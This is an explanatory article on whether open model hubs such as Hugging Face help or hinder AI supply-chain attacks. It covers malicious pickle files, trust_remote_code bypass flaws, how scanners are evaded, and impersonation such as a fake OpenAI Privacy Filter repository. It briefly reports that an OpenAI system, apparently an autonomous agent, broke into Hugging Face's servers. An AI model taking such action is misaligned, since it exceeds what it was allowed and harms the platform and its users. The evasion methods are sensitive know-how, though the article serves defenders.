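# Do open model and dataset hubs make AI supply-chain attacks more or less likely to succeed?

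## Model hubs, supply-chain attacks and what counts as success

A model hub is an online service where people publish and download AI models and datasets. It works roughly like a package registry for ordinary software, where developers fetch components that other people have built. Hugging Face runs the largest hub. Almost anyone can open an account there and upload files, and almost anyone can download them. Some uploaders are attackers, who publish files that steal passwords or models that misbehave when triggered, and wait for someone to download them.

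Whether open hubs make supply-chain attacks more or less likely to succeed depends heavily on what "more likely" means. It could mean more attempts, a higher chance that each attempt succeeds, or more harm per download. A hub can do badly on one of these measures and well on another.

### From publisher to running system

Hugging Face's documentation describes models, datasets and Spaces as its three main kinds of content. Spaces are small web applications for trying a model in the browser. Each model, dataset or Space is stored in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every change. A model repository holds the weights (numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), configuration files that tell other software how to assemble the model, and usually a "model card" describing what the model is for and where it fails. Some repositories also contain Python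 code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that newer model designs often include parts that a configuration file cannot describe, so the publisher has to supply the code that runs them.

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, and gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二，仅次于文本生成* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of Hugging Face's autumn report. The additions average about 6,600 repositories a day, too many for anyone to read before they go live. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says more than 18 million people use the hub. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and says it will keep the platform open, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend $13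 billion on Hugging Face* (2026).

In the simplest case, a publisher uploads a model to a hub and a developer writes a line of code containing the repository's name. When that code runs, a loading library fetches the files, keeps a copy on the developer's machine and builds the model in memory. An application then sends the model text or images. Later runs can use the stored copy without contacting the hub.

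Many models reach users through intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of hub downloads, describes a new layer of these, who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest of an earlier Hugging Face report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, the single-file format that people commonly use to run models on personal computers. Qwen's developers published 54 of them. Someone running Qwen on a laptop can therefore easily end up trusting a party that had no part in training it, although downloads may well cluster on a few well-known converters.

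Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced where models end up. For example, they found the name of a small sentiment classifier, downloaded over 655,000 times, in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and found it listed as an ancestor of 24 other models. Five of the repositories distribute the classifier inside ready-to-run software packages, so people who install those packages may never have heard of the model or its publisher.

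### Three kinds of openness

People call a hub "open" as if that were one property. It is three, and they affect an attacker differently.

Open publication means that anyone may upload, and it can exist without the other two. On Hugging Face, a publisher can gate a repository so that people have to request access before they download. If every repository on a hub were gated, anyone could still publish, but the general public would not have access to the files.

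Open access means that anyone may download. A company that offers its model on its own website has open access without open publication, since nobody else can upload there. Open access also brings less inspection than one might expect, because anyone can examine the billions of numbers in a model's weights but can learn little from them about what went into the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The problem extends beyond well-known models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

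Open inspection means that anyone may examine the files. The research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes its training data along with its weights, so outsiders can check far more than usual, but only Ai2 decides what goes into its repositories. Outsiders can also access the files, as is usually the case when digital files are open to inspection, although a dataset's owner could display every row in a web viewer and refuse all downloads. Permission to examine files doesn't ensure that anyone will, and Ai2's storage allowance on Hugging Face is now nearly two petabytes, a great deal of material for any volunteer to check.

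Open publication mainly affects how many attacks begin. Open access affects how many people an attack can reach, and it also gives attackers genuine models to copy and tamper with. Of the three, only open inspection could hinder attackers, if it helps people discover attacks earlier.

### Supply-chain attacks and the attack surface

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim gets from a supplier and trusts. The victim brings the attack into their own network, usually during ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to break in.

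Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways this can happen with models that carry their own code. An attacker can copy a genuine model, alter it and publish it as an improved version. An attacker can take over a trusted publisher's account and change the real repository. Or an attacker can tamper with the model between the hub and the user, on a mirror site or in a stored copy, leaving the original unchanged. Only the first depends much on open publication. The second would work just as well on a service with ten carefully chosen publishers, and might work better, because its users have less reason to be wary.

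Some crimes that involve a hub don't fit the definition. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that told its users to install an update and then fetched the malicious file from a Hugging Face repository. The victims weren't looking for an AI model, and the criminals could have stored the file on any large file host. A count of "attacks through Hugging Face" that includes such cases is more a measure of how much free storage is abused than of how dangerous it is to download models.

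A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input to it or try to enter it. A hub's attack surface includes the upload form, the discussion pages, the publishers' accounts and access keys, and every file format that loading software will open. It also includes the company's own servers, which an OpenAI system broke into in July 2026. An open hub has a larger attack surface than a website where one company offers five models, so attackers have more places to try, but that doesn't establish how many of their attempts succeed.

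### Five steps an attack must complete

An attack through a hub has to get through five steps before it has done what the attacker wanted.

An attacker must first publish the malicious material, which costs next to nothing on an open hub, so attackers can publish in bulk. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) describes a campaign in late November 2026 in which 175 accounts put up 3,501 Spaces on the same day, along with at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. The pages advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors through other sites to password-stealing software. JFrog, the security company that found the pages, thinks the attackers expected each batch to last a couple of days at most and had the next one ready.

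After a malicious repository is uploaded, somebody must choose to download it, and most uploads fail at this step, including honest ones. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A new repository from an unknown account starts among the least downloaded, so attackers borrow a familiar name or fake their popularity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a copy of an OpenAI release showed 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a figure that was almost certainly inflated.

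The attack must take effect, since a harmful file does no damage if it is never opened. Depending on the type of attack, code in the repository must run when the model loads, the user must follow a bad instruction, or the model must receive the input that triggers its hidden behaviour.

An attack must go unnoticed for long enough to succeed. Software that copies saved passwords may need only a minute, while a model built to give subtly bad answers may need to stay in service for months. Even after an attack is discovered, the people at risk often don't find out. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that a security scanner had publicly flagged and found that 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, were still named in code on GitHub. The flagged models include some with risky file formats as well as real attacks, and the most frequently named one is Hugging Face's own test file. The 22.1% is therefore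 evidence that warnings spread poorly, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed.

Finally, it must survive removal, unless it has already done what the attacker wanted. A hub can delete a repository in seconds, but it can't recall the copies. The flagged models in the same study had 419 fine-tuned descendants, and 1,239 Spaces used them. Attackers can also start again. After the repository behind the fake antivirus app was taken down, another appeared under a new name with the same malicious code.

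### Counting victims

The five steps give a simple formula. Let A be the number of attempts, and let each p be the chance that an attempt passes one step, given that it has passed all the steps before it. Then the expected number of victims, V, is

V = A × p(published) × p(chosen) × p(takes effect) × p(unnoticed) × p(survives removal)

This assumes one victim for each successful attempt. If a success typically claims fifty victims, multiply by fifty.

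Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of victims, but doubling the number of attempts then cancels the gain. The terms also tend to change together. If a catalogue starts checking every model before listing it, fewer attackers will try, and a smaller share of their models will be listed. But the attackers who still try are likely to be skilled and patient, and users who know about the checks may download whatever passes without inspecting it themselves. Stricter entry can therefore lower A and p(published) while raising p(chosen) and p(unnoticed).

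An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the different meanings of "more likely" can drift.

| | Open hub (invented) | Vetted catalogue (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 25% |
| Victims | 20 | 5 |
| Downloads served | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Victims per billion downloads | 2 | 50 |

The hub's 2% might arise if every attempt is published, someone uses a tenth of them, half of those take effect, half of those go unnoticed for long enough, and four-fifths of those either finish before they are removed or keep working afterwards (1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02).

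Either the catalogue or the hub can correctly be called safer, depending on the measure. For the police, who have to deal with every victim, the catalogue is safer, with 5 victims against the hub's 20. An attacker with one carefully prepared model would have better odds with the catalogue, at one in four, so the hub is safer by that measure. The hub is also safer for a developer deciding where to download from, by a factor of 25 (last row).

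It is even harder to predict what would happen if the hub closed and its users moved to the catalogue. If the catalogue's rate of victims per download stayed the same, 10 billion downloads would produce 500 victims. If the number of attempts and their success rate stayed the same, there would still be 5 victims. The table doesn't show which of these would stay the same, and much of the disagreement about open hubs comes from different guesses about this.

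The developer's preference for the hub also depends on an average, which can mislead when downloads are concentrated in a few repositories. Suppose the invented hub's downloads were as concentrated as theCUBE Research found the real hub's to be, so that 0.8% of them, or 80 million, went to the least popular 98.5% of repositories. If all 20 victims were among those downloads, the rate there would be 250 per billion, five times the catalogue's, while people who used only the popular repositories would face almost no risk.

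Downloads are an odd unit for measuring safety, because repeated downloads of the same file make the hub look safer per download without making anyone safer. A total of ten billion downloads is plausible, since Alibaba says that its models alone passed 3 billion in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). But The AI Wire reports that a single small model recorded 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or about 86 for each of the hub's 18 million users. Most of those must be automated systems fetching the same file repeatedly.

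Counts of real attempts so far are very small relative to the size of the hub. The security group Malspark found five malicious repositories in a scan of more than 3.27 million, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

### Compared with what

A claim that open hubs help or hinder attackers needs an alternative to compare them with. There are four obvious ones.

| Arrangement | Who may publish | Who may download | Who may examine the files |
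|---|---|---|---|
| Open hub | Almost anyone | Almost anyone, except where a publisher gates a repository | Anyone who can download |
| Hosted service | The provider | Nobody; users send requests over the internet | The provider and those it invites |
| Vetted catalogue | Publishers whose models pass the operator's checks | The public, or the operator's customers | Anyone who can download |
| Each developer's own site | That developer | Usually anyone | Anyone who can download |
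| No sharing | Nobody | Nobody | Each model's maker |

Whether open hubs seem to make attacks more or less likely to succeed can depend on what they are compared with. Compared with no sharing, a hub almost always looks worse, because a model can't harm people who never receive it, although people who train their own models still depend on outside data and software. A hub looks much better than a thousand separate download sites, because files can be scanned and problems reported in one place, and a single operator can take a file down. With hosted services, customers don't download a model file, but they have to trust one provider and can't examine what they are using.

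Defenders of open hubs argue that attackers will try everywhere, and that a hub whose files thousands of outsiders can examine will catch more of them, sooner, than any closed operator's staff. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who has an obvious interest, made a related argument in a 6 December interview, CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He called for more transparency in AI and said too much risk is concentrated in two closed laboratories. Critics answer that open publication gives attackers unlimited free attempts to reach a huge audience, while the inspection meant to stop them is voluntary, patchy and often too late.

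## Files that run code when a model is loaded

Software that loads a model may run code supplied by the model's publisher. The model's weights are only numbers and can't do anything to a computer by themselves, but an attacker can publish a model with malicious code that runs during loading, before anyone uses the model. That code can usually do whatever the person loading the model can do on that machine, such as read private files or copy saved passwords.

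Loading a model can run code through the model's file format, through Python code that the user agrees to run, or through a fault in the loading library that runs code the user has refused. The evidence on all three is about how likely an attempt is to succeed, mainly at the step where the downloaded file takes effect. It doesn't show how many attackers try.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object to disk. It can save almost any Python object, which suits researchers who keep changing their designs. PyTorch, the main library for building models, made pickle its official format in 2018 (Liu, Meng et al., *The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025).

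A pickle file is a list of instructions. To open one, Python runs the instructions in order in a small interpreter, which keeps unfinished pieces on a stack. Most instructions do simple things, like creating a number or adding it to a list. But one kind imports a function from any Python library on the machine, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. Pickle includes these because Python can't always rebuild a complicated object from numbers alone. The object's designer can instead name a function that rebuilds it. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack is the finished model.

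The interpreter cannot distinguish functions that belong in a model from those that don't, so it handles a call that runs an operating-system command the same way as one that fills an array. An attacker can therefore add one call to a genuine model and take control of the victim's computer while the model still works. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011. The malicious pickles that researchers have found on Hugging Face steal credentials, collect details of the victim's system or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine.

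Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default, which lets a pickle call only a short list of functions that PyTorch's developers consider safe. But many legitimate models need other functions. Kellas and colleagues tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader would not load. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

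Some library developers turn the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Anyone who loads a flair model in the documented way opens an unrestricted pickle, probably without knowing it.

### Safetensors, and how much pickle is left

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for encrypting model files, describes the layout as a header in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, followed by a block of raw numbers. A loader reads the header, which lists each array and its position in the file, then copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so even an attacker who controls every byte of the file can't make it run code without finding a bug in the loader.

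Safetensors makes model files safer by limiting what they can contain. The file doesn't describe how the arrays fit together, so the user's software usually gets that information from a configuration file and a library that already implements the design, or else from the publisher's own Python code. Attackers can still use the configuration file and the code, and the format doesn't stop them from publishing weights trained to misbehave or a chat template that alters what the model reads.

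Publishers who convert a model from pickle to a newer format often keep the pickle copy for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found that some publishers of fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had added a pickle of their training settings, although the original developers had released the models in safetensors. These pickles do no harm unless somebody opens them.

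In the latest count, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026, *DITTO*) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (9.3%). The repositories dated from July 2025 to June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The most popular of the pickle files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. They counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the two figures don't show that pickle use collapsed in little more than a year. More likely, most new publishers have moved to other formats while many older pickle files are still in use.

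Neither figure gives the share of models that depend on pickle, because many repositories offer the same model in both formats. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million.

### Custom code and the trust_remote_code setting

The trust_remote_code setting controls whether Hugging Face's loading libraries, such as Transformers for text and Diffusers for images and video, may run Python code from a model's repository. It is off by default, and a user who tries to load a model that needs such code gets an error message with a link to the code and instructions for allowing it. Once the user turns the setting on, the code runs with the same permissions as the user's own programs. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known model that includes such code.

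Users are supposed to read the code before agreeing to run it. Siddiq and colleagues examined more than 600 developer discussions about the setting and its PyTorch equivalent, and found that some people thought turning it on only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning, which fixes a download to one exact version. Many just wanted a model to load, and someone on a deadline will probably apply whatever fix is in the error message. The discussions can't show how common each mistake is, though, because people who understand a setting have little reason to post about it.

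To measure how much custom code there is, the same researchers collected details of the repositories on five hubs and counted those with a custom-code tag or with files whose names mark them as code that a loading library will run. They included everything on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library. Many Python files in a repository never run during loading, so the researchers traced which ones could, kept 67,009 of 128,487 files, and scanned them with tools that read code without executing it. The last two columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which two of the tools, Bandit and Semgrep, reported at least one weakness.

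| Hub | Checks on uploads, October 2025 | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automatic scanning | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | No documented scanning | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | No documented scanning | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each contribution | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |
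| PyTorch Hub | No documented scanning | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Hugging Face has the lowest share of models with custom code but hosts about four-fifths of all such models. Most of the weaknesses found in that code are not alarming, and none of the findings is evidence of an actual attack. Nearly 80% of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face are about using a debugging statement to check for errors. A third tool, CodeQL, flagged 5.2% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, and 98% of its alerts came from one rule about how code compares secret values. A fourth, YARA, which looks for patterns typical of malware, had matches in 7.0% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics file format.

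Semgrep's most common findings on Hugging Face involved unsafe ways of opening saved data, including pickle. A repository's own code can still open a pickle file even when the model's weights are stored as safetensors.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran the kinds of scanner that Hugging Face uses, which flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly examine saved model files and not the Python code around them. A repository with a clean scan result may therefore contain code that no scanner has properly assessed. None of the five hubs offered a full sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the code could run without reaching the rest of the user's machine.

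### When refusing the code isn't enough

Until the end of April 2026, Diffusers could run custom code even when a user left trust_remote_code off, which should block all such code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains why. Zaban and Shani work at the security company Zafran, which published the findings on 27 July.

Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first stage read the repository's configuration file to check whether the repository needed custom code. If it did, and the user hadn't agreed, loading stopped. Otherwise, the second stage read the configuration again from the downloaded files, used it to determine which code to load, and ran that code without repeating the check. If the two stages produced different results for a repository, the library could run code it had never checked.

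The stages could give different results because they used different rules to recognise custom code. The repository could also change between stages, but the gap was only about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker would miss most downloads. A GitHub user, Vancir, reported three more variants, some of which worked even on models loaded from a local folder. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the advisory for those variants, confirms that code could run even when a user had explicitly refused it, and rates the severity 8.8 out of 10.

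Hugging Face released a corrected version on 30 April, six weeks after Zafran's report, with the check at the point where the code loads. Diffusers has about 7 million downloads a month, so the faulty versions were on many machines, but Zaban and Shani describe no real victims. People who couldn't update at once couldn't rely on the setting alone, and the maintainers advised them to load models only from trusted sources that they had audited, according to the news site The Hacker News.

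The Transformers library had a similar problem. In *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, Underhill (2026) reports that researchers at Pluto found a way for a malicious configuration file to make the library run a stranger's code even with trust_remote_code off. The attack worked only on machines with a certain optional package, which is common where models run on graphics processors. Underhill gives about 232 million downloads for the vulnerable versions, but that figure includes repeat downloads and downloads by people without the package.

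Zaban and Shani found another weakness in Transformers. It affects people who have agreed to run custom code. In some cases the library fetched a newer version of the code than the one it had started with, so a user could read harmless code, approve it and then run something else. The library printed a warning but ran the code anyway. Pinning the code to one version prevents this.

Similar flaws in other software suggest that these are more than ordinary bugs in two libraries from one company. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five popular machine-learning frameworks and five hubs, then looked for faults in loading methods that developers present as secure. They found six previously unreported faults, each of which let a malicious model run any code the attacker liked. These included the first officially recorded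 flaws in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that describes a model's design in JSON text.

Loading a JSON file can run code even though JSON contains no program, because a file that can restore a complete model has to describe the model's structure, and the library has to turn that description into working objects. An attacker can try to describe a structure that does something harmful when the library builds it. Safetensors files avoid this problem because they don't describe the model's structure, but the configuration files that go with them do, and the Transformers flaw started in one.

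Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models and found that reassuring names and documentation led them to trust these settings. This trust makes a faulty safeguard more dangerous, because someone who relies on "safe mode" may load a file they would otherwise have avoided.

### How well scanners work

Hugging Face scans every upload with several tools, including an antivirus program and PickleScan, a scanner for pickle files. A pickle scanner usually reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions the file would call against a list.

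Some scanners use a list of forbidden functions. Listing only the few built-in Python functions that can run arbitrary commands isn't enough, because many ordinary library functions call one of them internally. Liu and colleagues searched common libraries and found 133 functions that an attacker could exploit this way. The best scanner they tested missed 89% of them.

Lists of permitted functions have the opposite fault of blocking harmless models. Each machine-learning library uses its own functions to rebuild its models, and new versions add more, so harmless models often need functions that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to solve this by analysing each library's source code to produce a separate list for it. In their test, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted loader, and both blocked every malicious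 one. An attacker may still get past a permitted list by misusing a function on it or putting something else in that function's place.

PickleScan, as Hugging Face runs it, combines the two kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function on neither. Qin and colleagues obtained the hub's results for 8,859 recent pickle files, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a model that recognises objects in pictures, and used a common Python function that attackers can also use. If a third of all files are labelled "caution" and even the "unsafe" ones turn out to be fine, users will learn to ignore the labels.

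Scanners can also fail before they check any list, because they first have to find and read the pickle. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described a technique it called nullifAI, which it had found in two models on Hugging Face. Both contained a reverse shell, and the hub's scanners hadn't marked either as unsafe. The pickles were damaged in a way that made PickleScan stop with an error instead of reporting the dangerous functions. Python runs a pickle's instructions one by one, so it would have run the attacker's instructions before reaching the damage.

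ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. The models looked more like a trial run than a serious campaign, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them.

Later that year, Liu and colleagues found that the gap was much wider. Across five libraries, they identified 22 ways that loading a model can open a pickle file, and 19 of these evaded all four scanners they tested. They reported the findings to the vendors, several of which acknowledged them.

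Three studies compare error rates for several tools. Kellas and colleagues used a mixture of real and synthetic malicious models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed three new types of attack and put each into 1,000 popular models. Qin and colleagues combined most of the Kellas collection with newer cases. PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall are loaders, not scanners, so for these two "flagged" means that the loader refused the model.

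| Study | Malicious / harmless models | Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| | | ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% |
| | | PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| | | PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 3,000 / 3,000 | PickleScan | 100% | 0% |
| | | ModelScan | 100% | 0% |
| | | ModelTracer | 10.6% | 0% |
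| | | PyTorch's restricted loader | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| | | Fickling | 0% | 94.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | 92 / 959 | PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% |
| | | ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | | Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| | | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan missed every attack in one study and caught every attack in another published within months of it, mostly because the attacks differed. Pradhan and colleagues designed their attacks to get around the scanners' lists. When they ran the same tools on 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, most of them from Hugging Face, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84.

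So scanners do well against attacks that someone has already reported but badly against an attacker who has studied the scanner, which isn't hard when the scanner is open source. Even the 84 out of 85 may overstate how well they do, because researchers used a detector to find the models in that collection, so it can't include attacks that the detector missed.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few examples to real hubs. One of their three types passed all five of Hugging Face's scanners. PickleScan marked the other two as suspicious, but the remaining four scanners let them through. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner never examined the uploads. The type that passed all of Hugging Face's scanners also got past PyTorch's restricted loader in 961 of 1,000 cases, but the loader stopped all 2,000 examples of the other two types.

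Sometimes a scanner reaches no verdict. *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), tested three scanners on 135 synthetic specimens, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 specimens. Those verdicts were all correct, but it left 48 of the malicious specimens undecided. ModelAudit gave a verdict on every specimen and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Some of those warnings were reasonable, since the harmless specimens included unusual saved objects that a cautious tool might well flag. The error rates from Qin and colleagues likewise leave out files that a scanner couldn't process, which for ModelScan were about a fifth of the total.

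Because real attacks are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise many false alarms for each attack. Suppose that one pickle file in 10,000 is malicious (an invented rate). A scanner that flags 28.7% of harmless files would then raise about 2,870 false alarms for every real attack, more than anyone would investigate. DITTO, which flags 0.7%, would still raise about 70.

Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, achieves its low rate by following the loading process without carrying out the risky operations, then having a language model judge the record of suspicious calls. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 attacks, mostly harmless demonstrations, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. These results come from its designers' own test set, which included no attacks designed to fool DITTO. Given what happened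 to PickleScan, I expect its miss rate to rise once attackers try to fool it.

### Open publication or unsafe formats

Critics of open hubs attribute this risk to letting anyone publish. The usual reply is that unsafe file formats and default settings cause it, and would do so no matter who distributed the models.

Several facts support the reply. Pickle files could run code long before model hubs existed. The Diffusers flaws were in software on the user's machine, and some of them worked on a local folder without a hub. Review by a distributor also doesn't guarantee better code. OpenMMLab's maintainers check every contribution, yet Bandit found weaknesses in 12 of its 16 repositories (75%), compared with 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face. The comparison can't show that review makes code worse, because OpenMMLab has so few repositories and the findings were mostly minor,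 but it gives no sign of a large benefit.

Formats and defaults can also change the success rate without making publication less open. In the invented example of an open hub with 1,000 attempts and 20 victims, half of the malicious files that somebody chose took effect. If safer loading cut that share to one in twenty, there would be 2 victims. The real gain would be smaller because attackers would look for other ways in.

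A format that can run code is dangerous only when someone hostile writes the file or tampers with it, so the risk depends partly on who distributes it. A small group of publishers who know each other could exchange pickle files for years without trouble, unless somebody broke into one of their accounts. Python's designers meant pickle for data from trusted sources, and ReversingLabs points out that this condition conflicts with the idea of an open platform. Open publication lets hostile authors upload files too, and pickle allows those files to run code when someone loads them.

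Restricting the file format is still the better way to deal with pickle. According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or look for a middle way that makes them as safe as possible. It chose the third. A ban wouldn't have made the hub less open, since anyone could still publish in another format. It would have affected nearly half of the popular repositories in March 2025. Among popular new repositories, it would now affect about 9%, so a ban on new pickle uploads would be much less disruptive than it used to be.

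Custom code is a harder problem, and the critics' argument is stronger here. Models with new designs need custom code whatever file format they use, and scanners built for model files barely examine it. Anyone can publish on an open hub, so users have to decide whether to trust the code's author.

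## Impersonation and reused account names

Someone has to choose a malicious file before it can run, so attackers pose as publishers that people already trust or register names that those publishers have given up. The evidence mainly concerns how likely a victim is to pick the attacker's repository. Some of it also concerns the number of attempts, because attackers lose little when a free account is exposed.

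### How people end up at the wrong repository

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the account name and the model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. Account names are unique, but any number of accounts can publish a model called privacy-filter. The account name is therefore the main clue to who published a model, but anyone can register an available account name.

The simplest way to impersonate a company is to use an account name that looks like the company's. *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, an article from the security company Protect AI, describes an account named facebook-llama whose repositories contained malicious code. The name sounds as if the account belongs to Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models.

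Attackers can also copy a genuine model's description word for word, or use fake likes and automated downloads to make the hub rank a repository higher. The accounts behind November's fake Roblox cheats gave one another about 340,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes), or roughly 200 per repository, according to TechRadar. Most of the campaign's Hugging Face accounts were created the year before, so avoiding new accounts would not have protected users from most of them.

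Fake popularity isn't essential, though. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes GitHub projects that appeared among Google's top results without inflated star counts, probably because the attackers had optimized the pages for search engines.

An attacker who takes over a real publisher's account doesn't have to imitate the publisher, because the account's name, history and followers are genuine. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software act for an account, and to review recent activity. The company had found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

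A publisher may delete its account, and somebody else may then register the name. Software that still downloads the old model by name will get whatever the new owner uploads in its place.

In 2025, researchers at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 "potentially malicious" lookalikes, mostly based on similar names. Only about 164 of them (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Similar names are normal on a hub, since people who convert or fine-tune a model usually keep part of its name.

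The same researchers found 302 lookalikes among 127,011 accounts, and found explicit malicious intent in 4.8% of the lookalikes, or about 14 accounts. They also found 625 lookalike datasets, and 42.2% of those they sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation.

These counts could also be too low, because a comparison with the 100 most downloaded models can't find imitations of less popular ones. It would probably have missed the best-known impersonation so far, which copied a model that was only a week or two old.

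### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a copy at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy had exactly the same model name as the original but was under a different account.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's own documentation, but changed one part to tell users to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched malware from another site and ran it in the background. The attack worked only on Windows, and on other systems the script failed without an error message.

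The malware collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other machines. It also took screenshots, then sent everything to the attackers. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account without a password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

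The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. The evidence is strongest for the likes, because all but 10 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns. There were 504 names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 made of an adjective, a noun and four digits.

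HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, which averaged nearly four a second. Some were probably real, since a repository at the top of the trending list attracts curious people. But many people who download a repository never run its scripts, and plenty of AI developers don't use Windows. The number of victims could therefore be a tiny fraction of 244,000, and nobody has published a better estimate.

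HiddenLayer issued its first warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the copy was still trending. Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning, Pacific time.

The attackers had been active on the hub for longer than that one day. Some of the suspicious accounts followed an account that had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, all with a nearly identical script. These repositories had names that imitated conversions and variants of Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models, and they seem to have attracted far less attention. HiddenLayer thinks the campaign may be linked to an earlier one that used a lookalike package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, because the two shared a server.

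### Fake Qwen2, Llama and Mistral models

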